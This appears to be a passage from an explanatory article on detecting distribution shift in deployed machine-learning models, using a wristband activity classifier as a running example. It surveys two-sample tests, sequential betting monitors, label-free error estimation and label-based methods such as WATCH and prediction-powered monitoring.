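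If a model will join an existing process, the developer can run it silently from the start, as the hospitals did. For models that guide decisions, *AI as an intervention* also recommends off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past decisions to estimate what would have happened under the model's choices. This works only if people sometimes made the choices the model would make. If a hospital has never sent a certain kind of patient home early, its records can't show what would happen if it did.

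The wristband's developers had neither public data nor an existing process when they made their first version. They could have asked a few hundred people to wear a prototype that recorded movement but displayed nothing, and to note what they were doing at random moments. Some of the volunteers would probably have been new parents, whose recordings could have revealed the problem with pushchairs before anyone bought a wristband. Volunteers may be fitter or keener on gadgets than later customers, so the developers would have needed to recruit widely.

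## Detecting a change in incoming data

Readings from the prototype's volunteers would also give the wristband's developers something to compare later readings with. After release, monitoring software can make the comparison automatically, without labels:

1. It keeps a *reference sample* of inputs from before release.
2. It collects a *window* of recent inputs. In this section, a window is a batch of many five-second readings, such as the latest 1,000.
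3. It summarises both samples in the same way, for example by how much the wrist moved.
4. It calculates a distance between the two summaries.
5. It raises an alarm if the distance is above a threshold.

Statisticians call this a *two-sample test*. They set the threshold by working out how far apart two samples from one distribution are likely to be by chance. If only 5% of such pairs are further apart than the threshold, the test has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to monitor AI with such tests because the tests have known error rates, unlike occasional manual checks. An alarm means that the inputs have probably changed. It doesn't show how the change affects the model, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*.

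### One feature at a time

Suppose the wristband records two features of each reading: how much the wrist swings, and whether the movement has the rhythm of steps. If sitting and ordinary walking are equally common, the arrival of new parents changes the mix like this:

| Readings | At release | More wearers push pushchairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting: still wrist, no steps | 40% | 30% |
| Ordinary walking: swinging wrist, steps | 40% | 30% |
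| Climbing stairs: swinging wrist, steps | 15% | 15% |
| Pushing a pushchair: still wrist, steps | 5% | 25% |
| All readings with a still wrist | 45% | 55% |
| All readings with steps | 60% | 70% |

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic* is the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative curves for one feature:

KS = maximum over z of |F_recent(z) − F_reference(z)|

Here F(z) is the share of readings at or below z. At the largest swing that still counts as a still wrist, this share has risen from 45% to 55%, a gap of 0.10. When the reference sample is much larger than the window, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of independent readings in the window. A gap of 0.10 exceeds this threshold once the window has about 185 readings.

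The *population stability index* (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, divides a feature into bins and compares their shares:

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of the reference sample in bin i, and aᵢ is the share of the recent window. With two bins, still and swinging, the PSI is only 0.04. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large change, so this change would count as stable. The rule also doesn't account for the size of the window. With ten bins and no change, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.09 for a window of 100 readings, but 0.0009 for a window of 10,000.

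### Several features together

Each feature in the table changes by 10 points, but the combination of a still wrist with steps rises from 5% to 25%, which gives a PSI of 0.37. Tests of single features can miss such a change entirely. If seated arm exercises had also risen from 0% to 20% of readings, while sitting and ordinary walking fell to 20% each, the share of readings with a still wrist would have stayed at 45% and the share with steps at 60%.

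*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares all the features at once. It uses a measure of similarity between two readings, usually k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical readings and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. Then

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(recent, recent) − 2 × average k(old, recent)

If the data has not changed, an old reading and a recent one are as similar on average as two old ones, and the result is close to zero. To find the threshold, the software pools the two samples, repeatedly splits the pool at random, and checks how large the result gets by chance. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of readings, so the exact calculation is slow for large samples.

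Developers can also train a classifier to tell old readings from recent ones, then test it on readings it hasn't seen. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. With 200 test readings, half of them old, it would need to classify at least 115 correctly for the result to be significant at the 5% level. The readings it most confidently classifies as recent also help explain the change. The wristband's developers might look through them and find many that combine a still wrist with steps.

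### The model's own outputs

The model reduces a photograph's thousands of pixels to a few probabilities, one for each possible answer. *Black-box shift detection* tests those probabilities instead of the pixels. It can run a KS test on each answer's probability or use a chi-squared test to compare how often the model gives each answer.

Software can also test the *entropy* of the probabilities, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is zero when the model is certain and highest when it gives every answer the same probability. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* points out that this test won't detect a change in lighting that doesn't make the model less certain. The test also won't detect a change if the model is confident in its wrong answers. If the wristband confidently labelled every pushchair walk "rest", the entropy would not rise, but a chi-squared test could detect the extra "rest" answers.

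### How the tests compare

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these approaches in a study that set the pattern for later work. They used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They then changed the test images by adding noise, rotating or zooming them, removing examples of one class, or making small alterations designed to fool a classifier. These are the shares of shifts that some of the tests detected:

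| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on the model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Chi-squared on the model's answers | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

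The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on the model's outputs did best overall, and it is convenient because anyone with a classifier already has those outputs. However, its detection rate varied widely by type of shift. With 1,000 images, it detected 97% of the strongest rotations and zooms, but only 40% of the cases in which examples of one class were missing.

The tests also detected a shift that nobody had introduced, between MNIST's training and test digits. The two sets are supposed to come from one distribution, but a classifier trained to tell them apart picked out many 6s. The training 6s lean slightly to the right, while the test 6s are more open and centred. This difference was harmless to the model, but a monitor would have raised an alarm.

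*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2023) proposes a test based on how often a model would answer if it did so only when its confidence was above a set level. The method uses a reference sample to choose ten confidence levels and calculate a lower bound on the answer rate at each. It then measures how far a window of incoming data falls below each bound and averages the shortfalls. For example, if the bound at one level is 40% but the model would answer only 25% of the inputs in the window, the shortfall at that level is 15 percentage points.

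The method stores only ten pairs of numbers, so its speed doesn't depend on the size of the reference sample. With a million reference examples, it took half a millisecond to check ten inputs, compared with 97 seconds for KS on the model's outputs.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the new method on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. With a standard image model and windows of 50 images, its AUC for separating shifted from unshifted windows was 0.95, compared with 0.87 for KS on outputs. With 1,000 images, both were close to 1. When the threshold was set to give false alarms on 5% of unshifted windows, the new method missed more of the shifted ten-image windows than KS did (84% compared with 67%), but fewer of the 50-image windows (17% compared with 27%).

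The method's significance test treats ten values from the same image as independent. They aren't, so developers should set the test's threshold from ordinary held-out windows instead. The lower bounds also can't detect a shift that makes the model more confident, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe a version with upper bounds for that case.

Two comparisons from 2026 show how much the results depend on the set-up. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained models on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others. One model's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Detection generally improved as windows grew from 16 to 64 images, though some tests worked well at 16 and others needed more. The detection rate was measured only on windows with a shift, so a test that always raised an alarm would score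 100%. The same KS test ran at different speeds in two software libraries.

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), Pullu, Arslan and colleagues repeated part of the 2019 study and got detection rates within 3 to 5 percentage points of the originals on average. They then altered an artificial label column in some of 137.5 million rows of data from the online shop Trendyol. When the change affected 5% to 10% of labels over a whole run, a fast approximation of MMD flagged 80% of the altered windows and 3% of the unaltered ones. It flagged none of the altered windows when the change affected less than 0.6% of labels.

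The KS test on single columns flagged every window, whether or not it had been altered. Two columns held identification numbers, and their ranges differed between the reference rows and the recent rows. This difference produced a KS gap of about 0.20, while the change itself produced a gap of 0.06. Pullu and colleagues have not yet separated the effect of these columns from the effect of how they sampled the rows. They also altered only the label and included it in the tested data, so the results don't show how well these tests detect changes in inputs without labels.

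### What determines sensitivity

The KS threshold shrinks as windows grow, and it is higher when the software tests more features:

| Independent readings in the window | Smallest significant gap, one feature | Smallest significant gap, 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 points | 29 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 6.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
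| 1,000,000 | 0.14 points | 0.20 points |

A window of 50 readings will usually miss the 10-point change in still wrists, despite the large rise in errors that comes with it, while a window of a million will set off an alarm over a difference too small to matter. To avoid such alarms, one of DataEval's tests calculates significance as if a window never held more than 75 inputs, so it responds only when the average shifts by at least about 0.2 standard deviations. Developers can also decide what size of change matters and ignore anything smaller.

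The last column of the table adjusts for testing many features. If a monitor tests 100 unrelated features with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, it has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of features, so each test has a 0.05% false-alarm rate. The monitor then needs about 2.2 times as many readings to detect the same change in one feature. A less strict correction limits the share of flagged features that are false alarms, which suits developers who want to know which features changed.

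Correlated inputs can also cause false alarms. If 1,000 readings come from 28 walks of about three minutes each, the software calculates that chance alone could produce differences of up to 4 points. Chance differences may actually reach about 26 points, as they would with 28 independent readings. Rabanser and colleagues left this problem for future work. For the wristband, one remedy is to use a single random reading from each wearer. Another is to keep each wearer's readings together when shuffling the data to find the threshold.

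The reference sample matters as much as the test. Falls are far more common in Pal and colleagues' wrist-sensor data than in ordinary life, so a monitor that used those data as its reference would raise an alarm immediately. The volunteers' readings would be a much better choice. Tests on a model's outputs need reference inputs from outside its training data, because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on.

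Developers also have to decide whether to update the reference. Comparing each week with the week before allows for slow, harmless changes such as seasonal ones, but it can miss a harmful change that happens slowly enough. Adding every new input to the reference has a similar problem. Kuang and Xia (2026) explain in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* that inputs from after a change contaminate the reference and make later ones look less unusual. A fixed reference avoids this, but someone has to replace it when the normal pattern changes.

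### Repeated tests and false alarms

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on fresh data every day, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days and will produce about 18 in a year. Checking one growing sample after every new reading also raises the chance of a false alarm, because the distance fluctuates by chance and only has to cross the threshold once. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) demonstrates this with bounds on a model's performance. A standard bound kept to its stated false-alarm rate of 10% at a single fixed time, but the rate quickly rose above 10% under continuous checking.

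Developers could make each test stricter if they knew how many tests they would run, but monitoring usually has no planned end. *Sequential tests* stay valid no matter how often developers check the results. They treat monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

For example, the software starts with one unit of money and bets before each reading that the wearer will be taking steps with a still wrist. Its money is multiplied by 5 if the bet is right and by 0.789 if it is wrong. As long as the true share of such readings is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.789 ≈ 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the game lasts. An alarm set at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off if the share stays at 5%.

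If the share rises to 25%, the money grows by about 25% per reading on average, on a logarithmic scale, and reaches 20 units after roughly 13 readings. A more cautious bet would multiply the money by 2 for a pushchair reading and by 0.947 otherwise:

| True share after the change | Readings to reach 20 units, bold bet | Readings to reach 20 units, cautious bet |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 13 | About 23 |
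| 15% | About 74 | About 52 |
| 10% | Usually never | About 145 |

The choice of bet affects how quickly the software detects a change, but not the false-alarm guarantee. The software can therefore adjust its bets as readings arrive, as long as it places each bet before the next reading. It can also divide its money among several bets and add up the results.

Sequential tests correct for repeated looks at the data but not for correlation between inputs, so these calculations still require independent readings. With the bold bet, two readings from the same pushchair walk are enough to raise an alarm.

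The game is fair only if the old share really was 5%, which the developers have to estimate from their reference sample. Kuang and Xia avoid this problem by betting on where each new value ranks among the reference values. Ninety-nine reference values leave 100 gaps, counting the two ends, and the first new value is equally likely to fall in any of them. If nothing has changed, the chance that the t-th new value falls in a particular gap is

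(1 + number of earlier new values in that gap) / (99 + t)

The software uses these exact probabilities to set odds that are fair even when the reference sample is small. Kuang and Xia describe one bet on values moving up or down and another on values spreading out or bunching together. They also prove that a small, fixed reference sample limits how reliably any test of this kind can detect a change, no matter how many new inputs arrive.

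A guarantee against *ever* raising a false alarm has a cost. The software may lose most of its money during a long period without change, and then need many winning bets to recover. *E-detectors* (2022) describes monitors that start a new bet at every input and combine the results. One version, which adds up all the money, follows a simple rule:

new total = (1 + old total) × multiplier

With this rule, the average number of inputs before a false alarm is at least the alarm level. Suppose the wristband's developers check 100,000 independent readings a day and will accept one false alarm a month. They would set the alarm level at 3 million units. With the bold bet, they would detect a rise to 25% after at most about 66 readings on average, compared with 13 at the old alarm level of 20 units. Multiplying the alarm level by 150,000 makes the wait only about five times longer.

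Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, apply this method to text and images. Their software uses past inputs to guess what may have changed, such as photographs becoming blurrier, then bets that the next input will fit the guess. In some versions, a language model generates the guesses in words, which also helps people find the cause. On three real data sets, including one from a clinical note-taking system, monitors that adapted their bets detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm level. The guarantee is only approximate, because the software estimates what is normal from a separate sample. In the experiments, 30 examples were enough to control false alarms well.

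A company with many monitors also has to control false alarms across all of them. Dolin and colleagues suggest doing this with methods that limit the share of alarms that are false and keep working as new results arrive.

### Testing the monitor before release

Developers can build and test almost all of a monitor before release. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2021) requires teams to write drift tests well before deployment, which it describes as earlier than standard practice. It also requires automatic logging of data distributions by release, and suggests running the model silently for a while to see how real data affects it.

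The wristband's developers could store some of the volunteers' readings as the reference sample and divide the rest into ordinary windows. These should be the same size as the windows in use and come from different people and times, including weekends and holidays. The developers would calculate each window's distance from the reference sample and set the threshold at a level that few windows exceed. If they set it at the largest distance among m comparable windows, the chance that the next ordinary window exceeds it is 1/(m + 1). A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore requires at least 99 windows.

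Pullu and colleagues wanted a threshold that 1% of ordinary windows would exceed, but they had only 29 windows from before their artificial change, too few to estimate a rate much below 3%. One window contained an ordinary change in daily traffic. Its distance was about 20 times the average and largely determined the threshold.

Next, the developers can inject artificial shifts. They could replace some ordinary readings with recordings of people pushing pushchairs, raising the share of these recordings from 5% to 10%, 15% and 25%, and measure how often and how quickly the monitor raises an alarm. They should also try gradual changes. In the Trendyol experiment, the MMD approximation flagged 95% of affected windows after a sudden change, but 71% when the change was gradual, because the first affected windows had hardly changed. The developers should also test simple faults, such as a stuck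 sensor or a feature recorded in the wrong units.

The waiting time includes the time it takes to fill a window. If the monitor needs 1,000 independent readings and takes one per wearer per day, filling the window takes ten days with 100 wearers but one day with 1,000. A drone that has to react within seconds can't wait for a large window to fill.

Artificial shifts test only the changes that developers think of, and the first customers may differ from the volunteers. The developers may then want to replace the reference sample with readings from the first month after release. They should first compare those readings with the original sample, because after the replacement any difference between volunteers and customers would look normal.

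## Telling harmful changes from harmless ones

An alarm from the wristband's monitor shows that the readings have changed, but the size of the change can be a poor indicator of how much harm it does.

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained models for eight tasks from one supply-chain data set, such as predicting an order's payment terms or its sales office. The models learned from records before February 2020 and returned sets of candidate answers meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. On records from after July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the sets contained the right answer less often than before, by 77 percentage points for payment terms and 0.1 points for sales offices. MMD, PSI and a classifier trained to tell old records from new all detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the correlation between their scores and how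 much less often the sets contained the right answer was at most 0.19.

Eight tasks are too few to show much, since a measured correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and all eight came from the same data. Lee also counted any PSI above 0.002 as a shift, when the usual threshold is 0.1, so it's unsurprising that PSI flagged a shift every time. The range of losses is better evidence, because the same disruption ruined some models and barely affected another. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a similar study of deployed supply-chain models, in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered to operations.

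Part of the difference comes from the models. Lee measured how much each one relied on its single most important feature, which developers can do before release. This reliance had a correlation of 0.83 with the loss across the eight tasks, and 0.85 across 16 tasks from nine fields. It was the best of five similar measures that Lee tried, so the 0.83 is probably too high. The correlation was also much weaker for random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43) than for the boosted decision trees in the main experiment.

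### One set of inputs, two error rates

Better detectors would not solve the problem of telling harmful changes from harmless ones. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that no method can work out a model's accuracy from unlabelled inputs under every kind of shift, even with unlimited data.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a clinic uses a model to predict flu from fever. Let x = 1 if a patient has a fever, and y = 1 if the patient has flu. In the training data, half the patients have a fever, and the chance of flu is 0.9 with a fever and 0.3 without one. The model predicts flu exactly when a patient has a fever (y = x). It is wrong for 10% of patients with a fever and 30% of the rest, so its error rate is 20%.

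After release, 70% of patients have a fever. If this is because a nearby clinic has started sending its feverish patients here, and fever still predicts flu as well as it did before, the change is covariate shift and the error rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%.

Another possible cause is a flu epidemic, which is label shift. In the training data, 75% of patients with flu had a fever, as did 12.5% of those without flu. If those rates still hold and 70% of all patients now have a fever, 92% must have flu. The model misses the quarter of them who have no fever, which is 23% of all patients. It also wrongly diagnoses flu in the 1% of patients who have a fever without flu, so its error rate is 24%.

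| | Patients with a fever | Error, fever | Error, no fever | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Covariate shift | 70% | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| Label shift | 70% | 1.4% | 77% | 24% |

The unlabelled data is identical in the last two rows, so the same alarm would go off in both, although the model has improved in one and got worse in the other. Any method that uses only this data must give the same estimate for both rows, and will be wrong by at least four points in one of them.

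Garg and colleagues show that an arbitrary model's accuracy after a shift can be worked out only if the assumptions about the shift determine the probability of each answer for each input. Assuming label shift is enough, and so is assuming covariate shift if the new inputs are all of kinds that occur in the original distribution. Which assumption is right can't be determined from the inputs, but people often can tell, as the clinic's staff would if there was an epidemic.

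Concept drift with unchanged inputs, such as the wristband's new rule for stairs, is worse because monitoring without outcomes shows no change to interpret. Solozobov demonstrated this on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club by changing the relation between applications and outcomes while leaving the applications alone. Four monitors tracked the applications and the model's scores, entropy and confidence. Because none of them used outcomes, they gave the same readings as before in every period.

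### Estimating error without labels

Developers who assume covariate shift can estimate the model's error on the new mix of inputs with *importance weighting*, which counts each labelled held-out example more or less heavily to match that mix. When pushchairs rise from 5% to 25% of the wristband's readings, each held-out pushchair reading counts five times as much, and the estimated error rises from 8.5% to 19.5%. However, that estimate relies heavily on a few pushchair readings. If the held-out data contained none, weighting could not make up for their absence.

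Garg and colleagues propose a method called *average thresholded confidence*, which uses the model's own confidence:

1. On held-out data, find the confidence level that leaves a share of examples below it equal to the model's error rate. For the wristband, 8.5% of readings would fall below this level.
2. After release, count the share of new inputs below the same level. If it is 19%, the estimated error rate is 19%.

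In tests on image and text data, with changes such as blurred pictures and new subgroups, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method works if the model becomes less confident about as often as it becomes wrong. This seems to be roughly true for many image models, but it isn't guaranteed. Like the entropy test, the method would miss confident mistakes, and its estimate for the wristband would stay at 8.5% after the rule for stairs changed.

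Another approach estimates the model's error rate by comparing its answers with how often each answer occurred in the training data. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), most of these estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, and they did not get noticeably worse as the detector's answers shifted. Using fixed training-data frequencies keeps the estimates stable, but could make them inaccurate if the true answers become more or less common, as flu does in winter.

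### Disagreement among plausible models

If the training data says little about some kind of input, several models could fit that data equally well and still disagree about the input. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this disagreement as a warning. Their method, D3M, has three stages:

1. In training, the last layer of the network learns a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single one. The average of these gives the model's ordinary answer.
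2. Before release, the software takes a batch of held-out inputs and draws many alternative sets of answers from that range. It records the largest share of inputs on which any set disagrees with the ordinary answers. It repeats this for many batches to find out how much disagreement is normal.
3. After release, it does the same for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 90% of the earlier batches.

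Unlike most such methods, D3M doesn't need the training data after release, which helps when the data is private or the device is small. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three shifts known to harm the model. The table compares how often alarms were raised by D3M, black-box shift detection and Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that retrains models during monitoring. The false-alarm rate was set at 10%, so a detection rate near 10% is no better than chance.

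| Data | Inputs in batch | D3M | Detectron | Black-box shift detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 10 | 89% | 97% | 16% |
| | 50 | 99% | 96% | 87% |
| A remade set of small photographs | 10 | 40% | 37% | 7% |
| | 50 | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% | 13% |
| | 50 | 69% | 82% | 46% |

Every shift in the table was harmful, so these results can't show whether D3M also raises alarms for harmless ones. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the methods they compared it with. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on older ones, accuracy clearly fell and D3M detected the change. These results are encouraging, but they come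 from a single hospital data set.

The results were also noisy. For the heart patients, the detection rate with 50 inputs had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. Because only the last layer varies, the alternative answers mostly agree, and the researchers had to add randomness to spread them out. With too much randomness, the monitor detects every harmful change but also raises an alarm when nothing has changed.

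D3M would probably work well for the wristband's pushchairs, because only four training examples cover them and plausible models could easily disagree. It would miss the new rule for stairs, because all the plausible models learned the old rule and would still agree with each other.

### Changed users or broken data

Recorded inputs can shift even when users' behavior hasn't changed. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will cancel, partly from how much they listen. If subscribers listen less, more of them will probably cancel. But recorded listening also falls if the software fails to match some subscribers with their listening records and fills in zeros. These subscribers are no more likely to cancel than before. The data looks similar in both cases, but repairing the software fixes only the second.

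Importance weighting assumes that the population changed. Its estimate of the model's F1 score was off by 0.01 when listening habits had changed, but by 0.16 when the matching had failed, which was worse than the error of 0.09 from assuming that nothing had happened. A method that assumes the data is broken was off by 0.05 for the failed matching and 0.41 for the change in habits.

Their own method, counterfactual model testing, recreates both kinds of change on old data with known labels. Suppose logs show that 40% of subscribers' ages have gone missing and the software has replaced them with a default value. The developers replace the ages in 40% of the old records with the same value. They then reweight the old records to match current subscribers, using only features the fault hasn't affected, and measure how well the model does. To find out how much a repair would help, they repeat the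 test without the fault.

Leest and colleagues tested this with six kinds of fault, including missing fields, out-of-date records and changed payment codes. With missing data in the subscription example, the combined method's estimate of accuracy was off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. The combined method was usually the best of those tested, but assuming no change did slightly better for F1 on a set of loans with missing data.

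The researchers introduced the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, gave the method a complete list of them. Such complete records are rare for real software. When only some of four simultaneous faults were listed, the method's errors grew, but its estimates of a repair's value were still more accurate than assuming the repair would gain nothing.

In a simulated twelve-week run, the method helped show which data problems were worth fixing. In week 6, the matching of subscriber profiles failed for many people, but repairing it would have helped little, while fixing the payment codes would have helped the most. In week 12, updating the old listening records would have lowered the F1 score. The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers cancelling nearly doubled from the week before. Leest and colleagues don't know why that happened. The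 method assumes that people with the same true features are as likely to cancel as before, so it can't detect concept drift.

### Counting errors once labels arrive

Labelled outcomes avoid most of these assumptions, because the developers can count the errors. They need few labels to notice a large change. Suppose the wristband's developers ask 65 randomly chosen wearers what they were doing at a random moment, and raise an alarm if the model got ten or more wrong. The alarm would sound less than 5% of the time at the old error rate of 8.5%, and more than 80% of the time after either the arrival of new parents or the change in the rule for stairs. To keep checking as answers come in, the developers would need a sequential test.

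The wristband is an easy case because wearers know at once what they are doing. Solozobov reports that labels take 30 to 180 days to arrive for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. An alarm based on such labels reflects how well the model worked when it made those predictions. If fraudsters change their methods in March and labels take four months, even a perfect monitor that relies on labels can't detect the change before July.

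Early labels can also be misleading. A borrower who stops paying after two months gets a label quickly, while one who will repay on time stays unlabelled until the end of the loan, so the first labels for recent loans contain too many defaults. Leest and colleagues limited their loan data to earlier months for a related reason, since recent loans appeared in it only if they had ended early. Developers can reduce this problem by comparing groups of loans at the same age, such as January's loans and February's loans, each after six months. This makes the comparison fair, but developers have to wait longer for it.

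Waiting doesn't help if some people never get a label. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of people in high-income areas, who may be more likely to attend the medical appointments that produce labels. Developers can use recorded features to estimate each person's chance of getting a label, then give more weight to people with a low chance. This works only if the features capture whatever decides who gets a label. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that a shift that looks harmless among labelled cases can hide a serious loss of accuracy in groups whose labels are systematically missing.

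### Checking labels against reweighted old data

An ordinary sequential test on labelled data can raise an alarm over any change, including a harmless one. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by first adjusting for changes in the inputs. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. A hospital doesn't need an alarm if it starts treating more young adults, a group well represented in the training data, but it does if the new patients are much older than any in that data or if a new microbe makes children seriously ill.

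WATCH measures each prediction's error, ranks it among earlier errors, and bets on the ranks as Kuang and Xia do with inputs. A second test monitors only the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH starts reweighting the earlier errors to match the new patients. If the share of young adults has tripled, earlier errors on young adults count three times as much. The main test then raises an alarm only if the new errors are still unusual.

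The two tests together suggest a cause. If the main test raises an alarm and the input test doesn't, Prinster and colleagues diagnose concept drift. If both tests raise alarms, the researchers diagnose a change in inputs too large to adjust for. The second diagnosis is less reliable, because inputs and right answers can change together. For example, a flu epidemic would probably set off both tests.

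In data on medical spending, a harmless shift began after 500 of 3,000 cases. The ordinary test raised an unnecessary alarm, while WATCH adapted and raised none. WATCH also detected real concept drift quickly. The table gives the average number of labelled cases between the change and the alarm, for WATCH and for a method that tracks how often the model's prediction sets miss the true answer. The first pair of columns is for a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the second is for a limit of one false alarm every 20,000 cases on average.

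| Data | WATCH, strict limit | Tracking misses, strict limit | WATCH, looser limit | Tracking misses, looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast under the strict limit, but under the looser one it was little or no faster on two of the three data sets. The reweighting made almost no difference to speed, so its benefit is avoiding needless alarms.

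The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the reweighting is accurate and that the right answer for each input hasn't changed. Early versions of the paper left a necessary condition out of the main theorem. The authors found the omission while reviewing the theory with an AI model, Claude Opus 5, and corrected it, which didn't affect the experiments. The main practical limit is that WATCH needs the true label for every case it tests, so it would run months behind on card fraud.

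### Adding a few labels to many estimates

Between no labels and a label for every case, developers can combine a few true labels with many guessed ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the labels, then use the true ones to correct for its mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimate is

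error = error on unlabelled inputs, by guessed labels + (error on labelled inputs, by true labels − error on the same inputs, by guessed labels)

Suppose a larger model guesses the activity for 1,000 wristband readings, and the wristband's output differs from 15% of the guesses. On another 100 readings with true labels, the wristband is wrong 20% of the time, but its output differs from only 16% of the larger model's guesses. The guesses understate the error by four percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 15% + 4% = 19%. This estimate is right on average even if the guesses are bad, and the software can learn to give bad guesses less weight. If the guesses are good, the estimate varies less by chance than one based on the 100 labels alone.

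The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong statistical evidence that the average error since release exceeds the original error by more than an agreed amount. The limit on false alarms holds for any kind of shift, including concept drift, and however bad the guesses are, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of current inputs.

In the experiments, each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs. As photographs became noisier, the average error of an image model passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor with no labels raised no alarm during the test. For a language model answering questions, the average error passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor using only true labels did so at about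 step 530. The guessed labels therefore shortened the delay in both tests, but most of it remained. Better guesses help somewhat. In one comparison, the alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the second model and at step 509 with a much smaller one.

Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm in most of these tests, and allowing a smaller chance would make the waits longer. The monitor also averages over the whole period since release, so it is slow to react when a model fails after a long good run. In the language-model test, harder questions began at step 200 and the average passed the limit 80 steps later. If that delay followed a sudden jump in errors, the same jump at step 2,000 would take about 800 steps to push the average past the limit.

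### When the model changes the outcome

All these methods judge predictions by the observed outcome, which fails when people act on the predictions. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can book follow-up appointments for high-risk patients, which may prevent the return.

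Suppose 40 of every 100 patients the model flags would come back without a follow-up, and that a follow-up prevents half of these returns. If doctors book follow-ups for half of the flagged patients, 30 come back, and the model's measured precision is 30%. If doctors come to trust the model and book follow-ups for all of them, only 20 come back. The measured precision has fallen by a third because doctors are making better use of the model. Follow-ups can also hide mistakes. If the model wrongly calls a patient low-risk but a doctor books a follow-up anyway, the patient may stay well and the prediction will count as right.

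The bias can inflate the model's measured performance in other ways. Feng and colleagues point out that a hospital might be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because the model had classified that patient as high-risk.

One remedy is to count only patients who got no follow-up, since no treatment changed their outcomes. But these are mostly patients the model rated low-risk, and the mix changes as doctors' trust in the model changes, so the monitor may raise too many false alarms. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that the approach can still be valid if the monitor compares patients with similar characteristics, and if either doctors' decisions depend only on recorded information or the bias in who goes untreated stays constant. If doctors trust the model too much, few high-risk patients remain untreated, and the monitor may take longer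 to detect that the model has got worse.

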